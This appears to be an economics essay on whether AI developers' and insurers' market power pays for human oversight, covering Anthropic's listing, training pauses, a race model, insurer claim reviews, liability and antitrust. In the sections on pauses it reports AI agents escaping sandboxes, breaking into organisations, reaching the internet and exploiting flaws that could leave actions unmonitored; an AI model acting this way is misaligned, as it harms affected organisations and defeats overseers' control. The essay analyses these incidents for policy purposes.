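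Anthropic has other uses for its cash. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. Without revenue, payments of $45 billion to $64 billion a year would use up its June cash balance in two to three years. Like the debt in Jensen's theory, the contracts commit the company's cash in advance. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so a slowdown in growth would leave it with the same bills and less money for reviewers.

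Investors supply the money because they expect large rents later. A developer's oversight budget can therefore shrink when investors lose confidence, even if its customers stay.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Buyers received about 5% of the company.

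Outside investors can't force Anthropic to dismiss anyone. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026) explains that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The founders keep 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more shares, although the arrangement will eventually expire. Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

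The listing still adds some pressure. Anthropic must publish results every quarter, and employees who own shares can see each day what their shares are worth. If the price falls far enough, the company will find it harder to raise money and keep staff. CBS News cites a study of 32 of the largest listings, in which more than half the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. A fall of that size would test the founders' willingness to pay for oversight much better than a successful debut did.

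OpenAI aims to go public in 2027. If it keeps losing money at its current rate, it will need more before then or soon after, so private investors may have more influence over its spending than public shareholders have over Anthropic's.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge and made pausing conditional on a significant lead over competitors. Since the median lead lasts about seven weeks, that condition would seldom hold for long.

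itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, describes this as the latest step in a gradual loosening, with every step at a higher valuation. In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing proves little, because the valuation was rising so fast that almost any change of policy would have coincided with an increase. The condition about competitors is better evidence that rivalry influenced the decision.

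Yet within months both companies had stopped work that they could have continued.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What preceded it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Rapid growth and a large fundraising | No end date |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | A model escaped its test environment | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic paused some higher-risk training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
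| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns | No end date |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model | No specific incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

A pause is a costly practice that can give people time to check what a system does, though it isn't itself human oversight. If the November delay made every later product six weeks late and Anthropic's revenue otherwise kept growing by 45% a quarter, its revenue at any given date would be about 16% lower, or $2.7 billion lower in a quarter like the third. The true cost is probably much lower, because growth doesn't depend only on new models and, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports,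 smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

### Why the companies paused

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet.

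During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Even a company that cared only about profit might stop for 11 days to find and fix such flaws. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

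Liability may have added to the pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and some of them could sue. Anthropic's prospectus warns that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A serious accident could also destroy a developer's franchise value, the future rents it would lose if it failed or lost its reputation. Anthropic has a great deal to lose, because nearly all of its $1.5 trillion valuation rests on profits it hasn't yet earned. But these risks existed before the summer, so they explain the pauses only if the incidents made managers take them more seriously.

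A political motive is harder to rule out for the November delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes principles for AI legislation. Investors were already worried about tighter regulation after the American midterm elections. As the Cournot example showed, a company that already bears a cost has an interest in a law that makes its rivals bear it too. Anthropic would have that interest even if Amodei sincerely wanted the delay for safety's sake.

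He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, the delay looks more like discretionary spending than OpenAI's repairs do. The founders could make this decision because they hold most of the votes, and they announced it only 11 days after the listing. But the delay may recover part of its cost. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that many recruits join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that rivals become more interested in those practices when they hear this. Competition for engineers could then support safety practices even though competition for customers discourages them.

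Competition seems to have limited how long the pauses lasted. The pauses of known length lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, so none of these was much longer than the median lead. The September pause at OpenAI and the November delay at Anthropic also came after months of incidents across the industry, when rivals were under pressure to slow down too.

Neither company did what its written statements suggested it would. Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its pledge. In October, thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, and a month later it delayed its next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An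 extension without a new incident would be stronger evidence that the founders will give up revenue for safety.

### The oversight gap

Alongside the November delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. If the total is 150 and each costs $1 million a year, which are both guesses, the transfer costs $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. The larger loss is probably the work these people would otherwise have done on new models.

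*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI companies use AI to do their own research. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing the AI's work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets, so the gap can widen even while the oversight team is growing.

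They separate both amounts from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools available for oversight. A company may have this capacity but not use it because of cost or negligence, so counting its reviewers measures its capacity rather than the oversight it achieves.

Automation can widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight its staff can provide. AI systems that do research can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and their errors may be harder to notice. The company may also employ fewer human researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. But automation can also narrow the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, better tools can make checking cheaper, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. People freed from routine work could spend their time on oversight, although Chan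 and colleagues note that they might instead make the models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

Suppose a developer's AI produces 100,000 pieces of work a month, and its 100 reviewers can each check 1,000. One piece in 100 contains a serious error, and a reviewer who checks it has an 80% chance of catching the error. On average, the reviewers catch 800 errors a month and miss 200.

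A year later the AI produces four times as much work. Better tools have doubled the reviewers' speed, and the AI's error rate has halved. The same 100 reviewers can now check half of the work. The 400,000 pieces contain 2,000 errors, of which the reviewers still catch 800, so 1,200 get through. That is six times as many as a year earlier, even though the budget hasn't changed and both the tools and the AI have improved.

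Doubling the number of reviewers would let them check everything, but they would still miss 400 errors, twice as many as at the start. To get back to 200, the company would also have to raise the chance of catching an error from 80% to 90%. It could catch more errors with limited staff if it knew which pieces were riskiest and checked those first.

At the software company described earlier, the load on each reviewer doubled in about a year. AI developers may have even less choice about their pace. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

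An analyst should therefore track both how much work needs checking and how much money is spent on checking it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how their researchers divide their time and how much they use AI for high-stakes decisions. They also propose reviewing past cases to see how well oversight worked, which would take more effort but come closer to measuring the errors that go undetected.

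### A large health insurer

American health insurers are more like the claims company. In many cities a few of them cover most people with private insurance, and patients who get their insurance through an employer can't easily switch. Patients seldom see how insurers decide whether to pay for treatment.

An imaginary insurer collects $100 billion a year in premiums and uses AI to assess requests for treatment. Every figure below is a guess, which a real insurer should replace with its own data.

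| Item | Guess |
|---|---|
| Operating margin before paying reviewers | 4% of premiums |
| Return that shareholders require | 2% of premiums |
| Requests for treatment | 50 million a year |
| Requests the AI system recommends refusing | 3 million a year |
| Cost of a careful review | $30, for 15 minutes at $120 an hour |
| Recommended refusals that reviewers overturn | 10% |
| Average cost of the treatment then approved | $2,000 |

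The insurer has about $2 billion a year to spend on oversight after paying its shareholders what they require. Reviewing every recommended refusal would cost $90 million in wages, which it could easily afford. Reviewing every request would cost $1.5 billion, or three quarters of the available money.

Wages are only a small part of the cost of checking refusals. Reviewers who overturn 300,000 of them commit the insurer to paying for $600 million of treatment. The insurer can still afford the total of $690 million, but it could raise its operating profit by about a fifth if it stopped checking. Its owners therefore have a much stronger reason to object to careful reviewers than to careless ones, who cost the same in wages.

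American law weakens this incentive for some insurers. It requires them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the type of plan, on care and improving its quality, or to refund the difference to customers. An insurer already below that minimum would have to refund whatever it saved by refusing treatment. Its profit would then fall only by the reviewers' wages, not by the $600 million.

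Ownership offers the reviewers little protection. Most of the largest American health insurers are listed companies without a controlling founder, so their managers, unlike Anthropic's, can't ignore shareholders. If investors value each dollar of lasting yearly profit at $15, dropping the checks would add about $10 billion to the imaginary insurer's market value, which could attract an activist fund.

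Technology probably won't delay the change for long, since very large firms have been quick to adopt AI. An insurer could probably automate routine approvals within a year or two, because patients don't appeal when they get what they asked for. Refusals should take longer, since patients can challenge them in court and regulators watch them more closely.

Some laws also require a person to make the decision. Since 2025, California has let insurers refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another licensed health professional makes the decision. Insurers there can't undercut their rivals by leaving that person out, but they can still save money by giving the person very little time.

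This can happen even without advanced AI. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months after a computer program flagged them, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed and $120 an hour, a review costs 4 cents instead of $30, and one doctor could sign all three million of the imaginary insurer's refusals in 1,000 hours.

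## Deciding whether to rely on market power to protect oversight

A regulator who wants people to check AI systems could leave a dominant firm alone and hope it spends some of its rent on reviewers. The best argument for this approach is that a firm with large rents has more to lose if something goes badly wrong.

### What a profitable firm has to lose

The future rents that a firm could lose are its franchise value. The claims company earns $30 million a year in rent after paying its reviewers, if it settles 10 million claims at $12 each. If investors want a 10% return and expect the rent to last, the franchise is worth

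$30 million / 0.10 = $300 million.

Suppose that dismissing the reviewers would save $10 million this year but add 4 percentage points to the chance of a scandal that makes the company lose its licence. The expected loss is 4% of the franchise's $300 million value, or $12 million, so the company keeps the reviewers. If a rival forced the price down to $10, the franchise would be worth $100 million and the expected loss would be only $4 million, so the company would dismiss them.

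Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same reasoning to explain why American banks got into trouble in the early 1980s. The government insured deposits for a fixed fee, so a bank could gamble with depositors' money and leave the insurer to cover the losses. For decades few banks did, because limits on competition made a banking licence too valuable to risk. Keeley studied 85 large banks between 1970 and 1986 and found that those with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default.

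Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the wider evidence "mixed" and pointed out that market power can also make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, which gives its borrowers a reason to gamble. Someone who must repay $105 will prefer a project that certainly returns $120 to one with an even chance of returning $130 or nothing. If the repayment rises to $112, the safe project leaves the borrower $8, while the gamble leaves $9 on average because the borrower repays nothing if it fails. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail, in the United States and in 134 less industrialised countries. Something similar could happen with AI if a dominant developer charged its customers so much that they had less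 to spend on their own reviewers.

In a later model, from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks may choose safer loans as margins shrink because they are closer to failure, but more of them fail anyway because they have less profit to absorb losses. The banking research therefore doesn't establish that rents make firms careful.

Franchise value also gives a firm no reason to prevent harm beyond what it can lose. If a failure would do $5 billion of harm, the claims company still loses only $300 million. It loses almost nothing from small errors that never become a scandal, which are most of the errors its reviewers catch.

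### Fewer teams in the race

Market power might also protect oversight by reducing the number of firms racing to build the most capable AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

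Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1, using the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for each case.

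| Whose skill each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would generally help. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

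The race model makes a merger look safer than it would be in practice. In the model, safety precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would take all of them. Real reviewers also have to be paid, and they annoy managers who want a quiet life. The winning team in the model suffers fully from a disaster, whereas the claims company bears only part of the harm its errors cause. The model is therefore more relevant to AI developers who fear a catastrophe themselves than to an insurer whose mistakes hurt other people.

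### What can go wrong at a dominant firm

A dominant firm's managers decide which decisions people check and what happens when a reviewer objects. They can end the checks without losing customers, because the customers have no other supplier. The firm's reviewers may prevent lawsuits against it while doing little for claimants whose complaints never reach a court.

Outsiders may not know what the firm is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic could check when it had planned to start the training it delayed in November. There is some reason to believe the delay was real, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but safety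 research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

Failures at a dominant firm can also reach more people. Suppose every AI system for settling claims has a 2% chance each year of developing a serious fault that reviewers miss. If one company settles all the claims, there is a 2% chance each year that a fault affects every claimant. If ten companies use independent systems and share the claims equally, the average number of people harmed is the same, but a fault in one system affects only a tenth of claimants. Comparing that system's results with those of the other nine can also reveal the fault. These advantages disappear if all ten companies rent the same model.

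Concentrating control of AI in a few people's hands may itself be dangerous. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would have no Western rivals to race, though it might still race Chinese projects. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends improving either arrangement instead of pushing for a single project. A dominant company could be worse than a single project, because governments would at least have a chance to write the project's rules before it started.

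In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. An agreed slowdown could help preserve that lead, whatever Amodei's motives.

Competition between firms is only one source of pressure to remove people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden AI takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers or soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

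This argument supports market power only up to a point. A monopolist may have no rivals in its industry, but it still competes for investors' money, and its government competes with other governments. A monopolist that no longer needs workers also has less reason to listen to them. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose include regulation and international coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. An economic crisis or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, but a dominant firm can dismiss its reviewers long before either happens.

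### A legal duty on every firm

Market power is an expensive way to pay for reviewers. Without reviewers, competition would bring the price of settling a claim down to $8. If the claims company faces no rivals and charges $12, insurers pay $40 million more a year, of which at most $10 million goes to reviewers. A law requiring every firm to employ reviewers would raise the competitive price to $9. Insurers would then pay only $10 million more a year than at $8, and all of it would go to reviewers. As the Cournot example showed, firms can afford reviewers when all of them must employ them, even if a firm that did so alone would be ruined.

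But the duty has to exist and cover the right decisions. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The law's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not private insurers' decisions on claims.

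Tam's *United States* describes state laws for developers of the most capable models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws require rules and reports, but they don't guarantee that a person checks any particular decision.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original bill would have stopped states from adding audit and reporting duties, but one sponsor now proposes to let stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses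 from January. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

A duty can itself create market power. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. The concern is reasonable, since a $5 million audit costs 0.05% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion but 5% for one with $100 million. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's exempts most small firms, but it also exempts small models that could do harm.

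### Liability and outside audits

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, and it can work however many rivals the firm has. In the earlier example, the claims company's reviewers cost $1 a claim and prevent $1.50 of harm, so they pay for themselves if the company is liable for all of it. But if only one harmed claimant in three sues and wins, the reviewers save the company 50 cents a claim, and a company that cares only about profit will dismiss them. Liability also gives a firm too little reason to prevent disasters that would cost more than the firm owns, unless the law requires the firm to buy insurance.

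In Europe, new product liability rules that cover software, including AI, apply from 9 December 2026. They cover harm such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused payment. American law has no general exemption for AI. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective AI products, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. People who are harmed still have to prove what went wrong, which is hard if the firm has the only records.

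Outside auditors can examine those records. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Amodei reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with much the same access to the company as employees.

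Audits don't fund reviewers' wages, and their quality depends on who chooses the auditor. A developer that can replace a strict auditor may end up with a lenient one, as the emissions-testing evidence suggests. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all developers. Auditors also need a sample with enough serious errors to show how well reviewers catch them. If one claim in 200 contains a serious error, a random sample of 500 claims will include only about two or three.

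### Agreements to slow down

AI developers could also agree to give people more time to check their systems. In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. In November, he called for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

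A private agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn a bare agreement between rivals to limit output, whatever its motive, but weigh the benefits and harms of restrictions that belong to a legitimate joint project. Developers who pool safety research and set their own timetables therefore face less legal risk than developers who promise each other to slow down. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members shouldn't compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public.

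The Cournot example shows why courts are suspicious. If six firms all pay for oversight but otherwise compete, each earns 34. If they use their safety talks to agree on output as well, together they can produce as little as a monopolist would. Each then earns 226, and the price rises by another 34, eight times the increase from oversight alone.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers have sued the companies, accusing them of illegally agreeing in September to slow development. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The case could fail because several executives publicly endorsing the same essay may not amount to an agreement, but the risk of a lawsuit could still discourage more useful cooperation.

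*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called "moat-digging". Mondaq reports that current and former officials think the law already allows genuine safety work. It cites official 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but that guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. A law that set the same waiting period for every developer would avoid most of the problem, because developers would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves.

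### Facts that should tip the choice

If an insurer is already dominant, a regulator can require it to spend part of its rent on reviewers. Allowing rivals to merge so that they can afford reviewers is much riskier, because the merger may be hard to undo and the new managers may spend the rent on something else. If the regulator has other reasons to approve the merger, it could make audited oversight a condition.

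Relying on market power makes more sense if a legal duty can't reach the firm's rivals. If those rivals operate abroad and customers can easily switch to them, a domestic duty may only move the work to firms without reviewers. A dominant firm's rents might then be the only money available for oversight. If the regulator can inspect every supplier to the market, a duty on all of them is cheaper than relying on market power and doesn't depend on managers' preferences.

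The choice also depends on the kind of harm. Liability works for errors that victims can notice and prove, and that the firm can afford to pay for. Catastrophes require checks beforehand. If developers would cut those checks to win a race, a waiting period that applies to all of them is more useful than liability. A merger would replace the danger of racing with the danger of concentrated control, and is harder to justify if nobody outside the company could remove the people in charge.

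A regulator may be justified in relying on a dominant firm for a while, because the European duties are a year away and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, she may have little to rely on besides the firm's own reviewers, so she should ask now to recheck a sample of their decisions. If the managers refuse, she shouldn't count on those reviewers to protect anyone but the firm.
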